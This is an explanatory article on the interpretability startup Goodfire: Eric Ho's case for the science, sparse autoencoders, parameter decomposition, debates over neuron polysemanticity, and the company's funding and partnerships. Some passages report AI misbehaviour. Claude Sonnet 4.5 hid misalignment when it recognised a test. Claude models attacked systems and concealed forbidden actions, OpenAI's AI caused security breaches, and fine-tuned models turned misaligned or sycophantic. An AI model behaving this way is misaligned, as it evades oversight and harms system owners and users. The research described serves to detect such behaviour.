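# Eric Ho on building a basic research lab inside an interpretability startup

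## What is Goodfire, and why does Eric Ho want basic research inside a startup?

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, a field called interpretability, and sells tools based on that research. Eric Ho, its chief executive, started it in 2024 with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam. Ho had previously founded RippleMatch, which uses AI to match people with early-career jobs, and Balsam had been its founding engineer. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had set up the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, according to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network's computation. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh its stated purpose, to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI, alongside shareholders' returns.

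A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine what the network computes. When the network processes a sentence or a picture, each step produces more numbers, called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. A neuron is one slot in a layer of the network, and its activation is a single number. Some neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

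The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, a concept, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations and involves many neurons at once. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap causes little interference when few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate the overlapping features. It is trained to reconstruct the first network's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x by f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are the dictionary's directions and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. A language model then proposes a label for each feature based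 on the inputs that activate it.

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who worked on the early evidence, disputes part of this story. He now thinks the field, himself included, misread that evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern models have one main function. So the cat-and-car neuron shows what "polysemantic" means, but it may not be good evidence for superposition.

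### The argument for looking inside

Ho made his case twice in July 2025, in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview with Sonya Huang and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay on the blog of his company, Goodfire. He thinks that within a few years people will want AI to run the power grid or make million-dollar investment decisions. Developers currently vet a model as a black box, trusting it if its evaluations and track record look good. Ho doesn't reject these checks, but he objects that they leave out available evidence. Anyone with the model's weights can also study what happens inside it, which ought to help predict its behaviour in situations no test covered. He compares this to drug development, where nobody would choose to test how people respond to a drug without also studying what it does to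 cells and molecules.

Ho bases much of his argument on two cases. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", and Ho suggests in his essay that with good debugging tools the company might have traced that hunch to a concrete change in the model. The other case is a study by Owain Evans's research group of what it called emergent misalignment. The group fine-tuned a model (gave it a little further training) on only insecure code, and the model began to praise Hitler and talk of enslaving humanity. Ho tentatively suggests that fine-tuning strengthens whole circuits, and that the circuits behind bad code are linked to other kinds of bad behaviour.

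Both cases show that developers do not know what their training has changed, but they are weaker evidence that interpretability would have helped. In the ChatGPT case, people noticed the problem by using the model, a black-box method, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A simple behavioural test for flattery might have been enough.

Ho thinks the inside of a network can be understood mostly because researchers have such good access to it. A neuroscientist can work for a long time to get any signal from one living neuron, while a researcher with a neural network can read every weight and activation and rerun an experiment as often as the computing budget allows. He also thinks the methods scale to larger models. Goodfire had trained SAEs on R1, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and since language models write the labels for the features, the labels should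 improve as language models do. Networks have also turned out to be more orderly than one might fear. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a DNA model built by the Arc Institute, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Few people have tried this kind of work, and Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers.

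Complete data does not by itself provide an explanation, though the point about access is a good one. Ho acknowledged this gap when he told Sequoia Capital that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a partial map, that the concepts they find "aren't totally clean yet", and that Goodfire had not worked out how to make precise edits that improve a model without side effects.

That edit is part of what Ho wants. He compares training a model today to pouring fertiliser on a tree and letting it grow wild, which produces incredible fruit but sometimes breaks branches. He would like it to be more like bonsai, where the gardener uses knowledge of how the plant grows to prune and shape it. Botha pointed out that shaping something is quite different from editing it. Ho said Goodfire meant to do both, and that he didn't yet know whether changing the weights directly or shaping the model some other way would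 work best.

### The steam engine

Botha also asked whether anyone needs to understand neural networks to profit from them, given that people made good use of medicines and simple engines long before they knew the chemistry or physics. Ho answered with the example of the steam engine. Its builders enlarged the boiler and raised the pressure. This worked reasonably well, but engines also blew up, and nobody could say what the right size or pressure was. Once people understood thermodynamics, engines became safer and more reliable, and large innovations followed. But Ho conceded that steam had already set off the Industrial Revolution by then, so people can get "a really long way" with a machine they do not understand.

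Ho concedes that steam engines came before the science that explained them, and the gap was long. He placed the invention too early, in the early 17th century. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used engine in 1712, Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and others completed the theory around 1850. Industry therefore used steam for more than a century without the science, and James Watt made his improvements during that time. Theory was also not the only thing that made boilers safer. Better steel, regular inspection and construction codes helped a great deal, and they have more in common with the testing that Ho finds insufficient than with the science he wants. Goodfire's website claims that every engineering discipline "has been gated by fundamental science", but steam is a poor example of that, by Ho's own account.

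The history does offer some encouragement for a lab that wants to do theory next to working products, since Carnot's science came from studying steam engines. But it gives no reason to think the science has to come first. For that, Ho relies on a separate premise about AI. He agrees with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he wants the science finished before very capable models are everywhere. Engineers could learn from a burst boiler that killed the people near it, but Ho worries that a failure in AI systems that run large parts of society might not leave the same room for learning. Someone who rejects that premise has little reason to share his hurry.

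Such a person could still accept a commercial version of the argument, in which understanding models is worth money well before any catastrophe. Amodei says opacity already keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, because no one can put firm limits on a model's errors. Opacity can also be a legal obstacle in mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

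### Why a separate company

The large AI developers have the models and the money, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had interpretability teams when Huang asked Ho why the research should happen in a startup. Ho answered that a startup can be independent, whereas a team inside a developer mostly studies that developer's own models. Such a team can make "incredible progress that way", he said, but he thinks the field badly needs a third party's view. An outside lab can also work with partners in many fields and compare what it finds across models of language, images, video and genomes.

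The argument from breadth is the stronger of the two. Scientific models have an external standard of truth that language models lack. When Goodfire trained SAEs on Evo 2, it could check the features against known biology, such as annotated genes and types of RNA, before asking whether the unexplained ones represented something new. A lab inside a chatbot company would have less reason to seek partners with scientific models. The need for a third party is an argument for independence from the big developers, which a university group or a charity could also offer. Ho did not compare those options with a startup in the interview. A startup's independence also depends on its owners, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership.

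Companies have customers, which universities mostly lack, and Ho's colleagues have been more explicit than he has about how customers help the science. Myra Deng, the head of product, and Mark Bissell, a member of the technical staff, described the process on another podcast, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Goodfire looks for things that do not work in machine learning, partly by having McGrath spend a lot of time with customers. It applies the best current method, sees where the method fails, and turns that failure into a research question.

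Deng gave two examples. Goodfire's first programming interface let customers steer a model by turning features up or down, but this worked less well than ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, so the researchers went back to work on steering. The company also tried to detect unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination, with probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Probes trained on SAE features often did worse than probes trained on the raw activations, which was surprising because the features were supposed to be the cleaner signal. Much of the team's research now concerns what should come after SAEs.

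The best reason given for putting basic research inside a startup is that a paying customer finds out quickly whether a method works, while a benchmark designed by the method's inventors may not show this. But customers only bring the problems they have, so someone has to protect the budget for general questions about how networks work that aren't tied to a product. In the interview and the essay, Ho gives no figure or rule for dividing staff and time between product and research, and neither do Deng and Bissell. Bissell called Goodfire an AI research company "above all else". He said it has a little over 40 people and nearly all of them move between research, engineering and product, so there may be no formal split.

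### Whom Ho recruited

Ho told Sequoia Capital that assembling the team had taken up much of the previous year. Botha teased him that most of the researchers he mentioned seemed to have ended up at Goodfire, which was partly true. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI on the papers that launched mechanistic interpretability, alongside Chris Olah, whom many regard as the field's founder. He had also begun the work there on using language models to label neurons. He had not yet joined Goodfire when it announced its first funding in August 2024, and Deng quoted him on the "critical gap" between frontier research and practical use. By July 2025 he was on the staff. Owen Lewis came from outside the field, having worked on coding agents as a senior staff research scientist at Google.

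The most telling hire was Lee Sharkey. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed his affiliation as Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Six months later he was leading a group at Goodfire that tries to interpret a network's weights instead of its activations. Ho says that a group at Apollo under Sharkey "first pioneered sparse autoencoders for language models" and that Anthropic then popularised them.

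The publication record mostly supports this. In December 2022, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using SAEs to take features out of superposition. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, with Sharkey as the last author, published a full paper on SAEs in language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October. But Sharkey's work on SAEs began before Apollo existed, and several of the people who did it never belonged to Apollo. The underlying idea was also older. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied sparse dictionary learning, a closely related method, to a language model.

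Ho says many of these people came because they agreed with him about the need for an independent view. This is an employer's account of his staff's motives, and it is probably incomplete. Notably, though, a co-inventor of the field's most popular tool joined the company to work on something meant to replace it.

### The 2028 prediction and the retreat elsewhere

At the end of the interview, Huang asked whether anyone would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, and if so, when. Ho thought it could happen, perhaps only after researchers had rethought the basic units of computation, and predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out." He had opened that round of questions by joking that he would look back in 2035 on how wrong he had been. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he calls the timeline "uncertain" and success "not guaranteed",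 and says nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour an explanation can ultimately cover. The essay is a better guide to what he believes because he wrote it with more care. The 2028 prediction is also hard to judge, since Ho did not say what would count as having figured it all out.

Others in the field were already setting less ambitious goals. In the same month, Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Wiblin, Nanda had given up hope of full reverse-engineering and would settle for picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, alongside other safety methods. In December, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would stop seeking a complete account of neural networks and work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, checking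 its progress against concrete tasks.

Their reasons come largely from working with SAEs for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but Nanda and colleagues could not say what a better score meant, or how much error was too much when some was certain. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Goodfire had similarly disappointing results with its own probes. These results are a problem for Ho in particular, because he had told Sequoia Capital that researchers could measure the share of a network they can reconstruct and work to increase it, which is very close to the measure that misled DeepMind's team.

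Nanda's team also pointed to a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of the company's existing safety tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This did not require understanding the whole model, and in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that the simple technique had beaten more complex ones.

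A year later Anthropic made a similar shift. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms in full, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and the need for help with safety has become urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals fewer problems. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

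The first half of Ho's argument, that black-box monitoring is getting worse, looks better supported at the end of 2026 than when he made it, and Lindsey gives it as a reason for urgency. But two of the strongest teams in the field no longer back the second half, that a complete science is within reach in a few years. One of those teams belongs to a company that had invested in Goodfire and whose chief executive gave Ho his image of a race.

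A general reply on Ho's side appears in a comment under the DeepMind post, by a critic whom others in the thread call Richard. He argues that important discoveries seldom come from people who first work out how the discovery will pay off, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what mechanics or evolution would be good for. Ho makes a similar point in his essay, where he says that "the most impactful science happens where things might not bear fruit." Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. He is probably right, but both claims can be true, and Nanda and colleagues themselves say that they can't rule out success for the ambitious programme and don't think it should stop. If the big developers leave the long-range work, the case for someone else doing it gets stronger, though it is less clear whether a venture-funded company can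 afford to.

Goodfire's own researchers also give a more specific answer, which is that the big teams may have given up on a problem that was easier than it looked. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks were never badly tangled, so researchers can study neurons directly without first training a second network to unscramble them. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. If this holds up, it removes one of the main obstacles that made a full account of a network seem hopeless. Even then, a list of what each neuron does would be some way from explaining how they produce an answer together.

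## How does Goodfire try to read a network's weights and neurons directly?

In July 2025 Ho told Sequoia Capital that most interpretability methods in practical use worked on activations, while Sharkey's group worked on weights. He also suspected that the right "units of computation" might not look like features and circuits. Goodfire has since pursued two candidates for these units. Sharkey's group splits the weights into small parts, while Cammarata and several colleagues argue that neurons were good units all along.

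### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE shows which concepts are active at some point in a model, but not how the weights computed them. Its results also depend on its size. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, as if "dog" became a list of breeds, and the method gives researchers no way to tell which version the model uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) cite this problem, known as feature splitting, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* as a reason to look for another method. They also object that SAEs ignore how features lie relative to one another. For example, an SAE would reduce the helix on which language models represent numbers to a list of separate directions.

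SAEs have done badly in some practical comparisons too. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University points to AxBench, a benchmark on which they did worse than simple baselines. They are also awkward to use for the precise edits Ho wants. An SAE is a separate network, so a researcher who finds a feature in it still has to work out which of the original model's weights to change.

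### Splitting the weights into parts

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. Parameter decomposition rewrites each matrix W as a sum of much simpler grids:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each part is a grid made by multiplying every number in a list U by every number in a list V. If U is (2, 1) and V is (1, 3), the part has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Mathematicians call such a grid rank-one. When activations x arrive, the part computes a single number for how far they point along V, then outputs U scaled by that number. So each part reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method pick out mechanisms that overlap.

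Any matrix can be split like this in endlessly many ways, and training has to choose a useful one. Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to add up to the original weights, and they want as few parts as possible to matter for any given input. To decide which parts matter, they attach a tiny network to each part that predicts its importance g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. During training they multiply the part by a random mask:

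m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the part stays at full strength. If g is 0.1, the mask can fall anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The model's output has to stay about the same whether the part runs at a tenth of its strength or all of it, so the part must hardly matter for that input. A penalty on the importances, the sum of gᵖ over all the parts with p a positive number, pushes every g towards zero. An importance therefore stays high only if lowering it would spoil the output. The full training loss is

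L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_output + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance

The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The output term measures how much the masking changes the model's predictions. The layerwise term measures the same change when only one layer is masked at a time, which makes training less noisy. The researchers choose the β's.

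A simpler check, switching off all the unimportant parts at once, can miss parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so the check would count both as unused. Random masks often weaken one more than the other, which changes the output. They also discourage feature splitting. If training broke one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one copy as important at a time, the masks would keep switching the others back on and ruin the result.

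### From toy models to a small language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced an earlier, attribution-based version of the idea. It was hard to use because every component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components each input would need. The method estimated importance from gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes and often poorly predict what happens when a component is removed. The stochastic version fixes all three problems by using rank-one components, learning how important each one is, and actually removing components.

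Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them, so its weight matrix should contain five mechanisms, one per input. The researchers made 20 parts available, and training used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The five parts pointed in the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 1.000) and were 0.993 of the right length, compared with about 0.9 for the older method.

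Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The attribution-based method had split its output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, and the researchers had believed that result. The stochastic method found a single mechanism spanning the whole matrix. The researchers now think the earlier answer was wrong because they had guessed the number of active components badly. This is progress, but it's also a little worrying, because the older method's inventors accepted a plausible wrong answer on a network with 50 neurons, and nobody knows the right answer for a real language model.

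Sharkey's group has since moved on to a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. DeepSeek's R1, on which Goodfire trained SAEs, is about 10,000 times larger. The group's new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as the importances allow, because random masks seldom find the worst combination.

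They made 38,912 parts available for the model's 24 weight matrices, and training used 9,972 of them. At any one position in a text, about 205 parts mattered. Making more parts available did not increase the number in use, which is good evidence against feature splitting. Many parts have roles that people can understand. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. In one attention layer, a part that responds to forms of "to be" works with a part that responds to "it" to pick out phrases like "it is". SAEs and similar tools have struggled with attention layers, partly because a computation there can spread over several of the layer's units, called heads. The researchers also changed by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

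The decomposition still misses a lot. The original model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), is 2.71. Keeping only the parts that have some importance for each input raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also reports a search for masks on the supposedly unimportant parts that damage the model's predictions. The divergence between the masked and original models' predictions, which is zero when they agree, was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160. Although the researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, this increase means that parts marked as unimportant can strongly affect predictions in combination.

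Repeated runs also produce different parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, note that when two decompositions of this model start from different random numbers, the best-matching parts have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this difference may not matter, since parts that always work together can be divided up in many equally good ways. But if the parts are the model's real mechanisms, one would hope for a closer match between runs.

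It is unclear how soon this will work on larger models. In May 2026, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). In July, Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote that scaling it "requires vast compute" and is "a costly and risky endeavor". They offer a less compute-intensive version that decomposes only what the model does on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one catch-all component. On CSS, the code that styles web pages, this version used about 7% of the full decomposition's computation and found 1,638 parts.

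They also used it to edit a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The model had memorised two lines that Python programmers usually write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found the parts that supply the endings and swapped their output directions. The model then completed each line with the other's ending, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried the swap on only two pairs of parts, so they did not pick a success out of many failures. This is close to the clean edit that Ho said in 2025 Goodfire had not yet managed. But the model is tiny by current standards and, as they acknowledge, a memorised line of code is an easy target.

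The least encouraging test comes from outside Goodfire. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
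|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues ran this comparison and invented the rival method, and Sharkey's group might well tune VPD better. Still, the scores on the two larger models stayed near chance even under Goodfire's rule that a part counts as active only if its importance passes a small threshold, which makes the test easier for VPD. Cao and colleagues think this is because VPD learns partly from the model's final output, so the training signal has to travel back through every later layer. Their own method compares each matrix's output with a reconstruction of it.

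Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, which is about three times the size of Goodfire's model, excluding the vocabulary. Whether that beats Goodfire's record depends on what counts as a decomposition. They dropped the explicit requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that any combination of unused parts can be removed, and they tied each part to a feature in the activations, much as an SAE does. So they reached larger models by giving up some of what was supposed to make parameter decomposition better than SAEs. Their parts still allowed much more precise edits than VPD's, which raises the question of how much the stricter requirements help at this size.

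### The case for ordinary neurons

SAEs and parameter decomposition both start from the idea that a network's units are too tangled to study directly. Ho accepted this in 2025, when he told Sequoia Capital that superposition was "real". His employee Cammarata disputed the idea in a long essay published in October 2026, which drew wide attention, including from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

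Much of the essay revisits InceptionV1, the image model that the field's early examples came from. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that nothing retrieves it and he never saw a second example.

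His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons had looked interpretable. He used later improvements to the model's architecture but kept its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. This shouldn't have happened if the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network lacked room, since its size hadn't changed. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

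The evidence for language models is looser. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2–4%. He thinks many neurons that look mixed developed from one idea. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person with enough imagination can connect almost any two things. Watching the neuron during training guards against this, but the 90% figure still depends on what someone counts as one job, and Cammarata says it is only a rough guide.

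Tigges and colleagues ran more formal tests in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. In 95% of cases, a judge model given only the description correctly predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison with random text made the task easier.

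In a harder test, the researchers checked whether a neuron's description could replace the neuron. They disabled the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This is hard to explain if the descriptions merely summarise examples the agents had already seen. But these tests mostly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

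### What other researchers made of it

Potts, who is himself critical of SAEs, thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both comments appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* and predate the more formal study by Tigges and colleagues.

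In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that that study left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the same model needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. This correction is modest, but the absolute number of neurons is a more serious problem. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow a computation with 286,000 active neurons by reading descriptions one at a time, however good the descriptions are.

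testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on all of these. inneratom-ai explicitly invited Goodfire to reply, but neither post had any comments soon after it went up.

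Goodfire's approach has some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but it adds the same output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The question is still open even at Anthropic, though. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) treats neurons as polysemantic and superposition as an obstacle to reading the weights.

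### Do the two lines of work conflict?

The two approaches do conflict over MLP layers. VPD trains a separate decomposition there, which Cammarata thinks is unnecessary. VPD's designers justify it partly by saying that neurons don't always correspond to single computations.

But one of those designers now comes close to Cammarata's view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running vector for each position in a text that every layer reads and adds to) but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the neurons were packed with overlapping mechanisms, one would expect more parts than neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the whole decomposition, including the attention layers, uses only 9,972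 parts.

This evidence is limited because the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned, and the missing mechanisms could be the ones that overlap. A low count also doesn't show that each neuron is a natural unit, since a single part can use many neurons.

In 2025, Ho told Sequoia Capital that every neuron, "or at least every single layer", has to encode more concepts than it has dimensions. If Linsefors is right, the claim about neurons is wrong, but a version of the claim about layers could still hold for the residual stream. Both methods would still be useful, because attention layers have no neurons of this kind, and VPD has the most to offer there. For MLP layers, researchers could write descriptions of the neurons in Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model and check whether VPD's parts correspond to them. If most do, there would be little reason to run the decomposition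 on those layers, since the neurons are already part of the model.

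## Who pays for the research, and can the lab stay independent?

Nobody is likely to pay for a decomposition of a four-layer language model, so that kind of work has to be funded some other way. Ho didn't say outright, either to Sequoia Capital or in his essay, that sales of Goodfire's products cover it, though one might expect him to.

Ho came closest to answering this before Goodfire existed, in a December 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued for starting for-profit safety companies. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, quotes him as writing that "for-profit organizations could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit", and that more groups would then work on safety by "tapping into a different pool of resources". Those "resources" could equally be investors' money or customers' money. He also expected that startups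 working on short-term safety problems would end up well placed to work on long-term ones.

Goodfire has since made a somewhat different claim, that customers and safety researchers want the same thing. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its February 2026 funding round, the company calls itself a research lab "at our roots" and commits itself to basic research. It also writes that customers want to be able to design, edit and debug models reliably before trusting them with important work, which is much the same ability it thinks alignment needs. The claim could be true even if customers paid for very little of the research. In the announcement, Ho is quoted describing interpretability as "the toolset for a new domain of science" and doesn't mention customers or revenue.

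### Money from investors and money from sales

Goodfire has announced three funding rounds totaling $207 million. Deng announced the first, and the company described the second in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
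| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's last round valued the company at $1.25 billion and supplied nearly three quarters of its total funding. Goodfire said it would spend the money it raised in 2025 on research and Ember, its first commercial platform, but did not say how much would go to each.

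Goodfire has not published its revenue, but its prices give some idea of the scale. Ember, which went on sale in December 2024, let customers read and adjust the features inside Meta's Llama models. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for a small model and $1.90 for a larger one, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran the larger model nonstop at that limit for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 3,000 such customers to earn as much in a year as it raised in its last funding round.

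Its newer product, Silico, is a platform on which an AI agent runs long machine-learning experiments. Nathan Labenz reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that it costs companies $1,000 a month per user. Goodfire plans discounts and grants for safety researchers. The company also sells research projects in which its engineers work closely with a customer, and Labenz says these "can easily reach 7 figures". A $1 million project brings in about as much as 80 Silico users do in a year.

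If Goodfire had 40 staff and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, it would need 40 projects a year at $1 million each, or more than 3,300 Silico users, to cover its costs. The staffing and cost figures are only a guess, and the staff has probably grown since Bissell put it at a little over 40. Without any sales, the last funding round would cover those costs for nearly four years. Sales may well be paying for some of the research by now, but the public record shows only funding from investors.

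### What partners contribute besides cash

Goodfire calls many of the organisations it works with partners, and it is often unclear who pays whom. It announced a project with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, to study what AI models trained on genomes have learned about disease. The announcement did not mention a fee, but it disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue it receives on patient care, education and research. Mayo may therefore eventually receive money from the technology. Goodfire's funding announcements also do not mention any payment from the Arc Institute, the nonprofit behind Evo 2.

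These partners bring models and subject experts. Patrick Hsu, Arc's co-founder, credits Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. An interpretability lab would struggle to check a DNA model's features against known biology by itself. Mayo's medical staff could similarly help distinguish real signs of disease from quirks of the data. Access to these models and experts is the best-documented way Goodfire's partnerships have helped its science, and it doesn't depend on the partner paying anything.

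A lab doesn't always need a partnership to get access to a model, though. Arc released Evo 2 openly, and DeepSeek released the weights of R1. Ai2, a nonprofit, publishes its language models along with their training data and code. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used those releases to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. A lab funded entirely by a charity could have done the same work. A commercial relationship matters more when a developer keeps its models private, as the largest American developers do with their best models.

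Customers can also show which methods fail, as they did with Goodfire's early steering tools. Silico began as an internal tool, and Goodfire needed something like it for its own researchers anyway. Selling it can now recover part of the cost while outside users find its faults. But customer feedback helps most with methods that already work well enough to sell. Parameter decomposition's inventors are still testing it on small models, so customers can teach them little about it yet.

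### The talks with OpenAI

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

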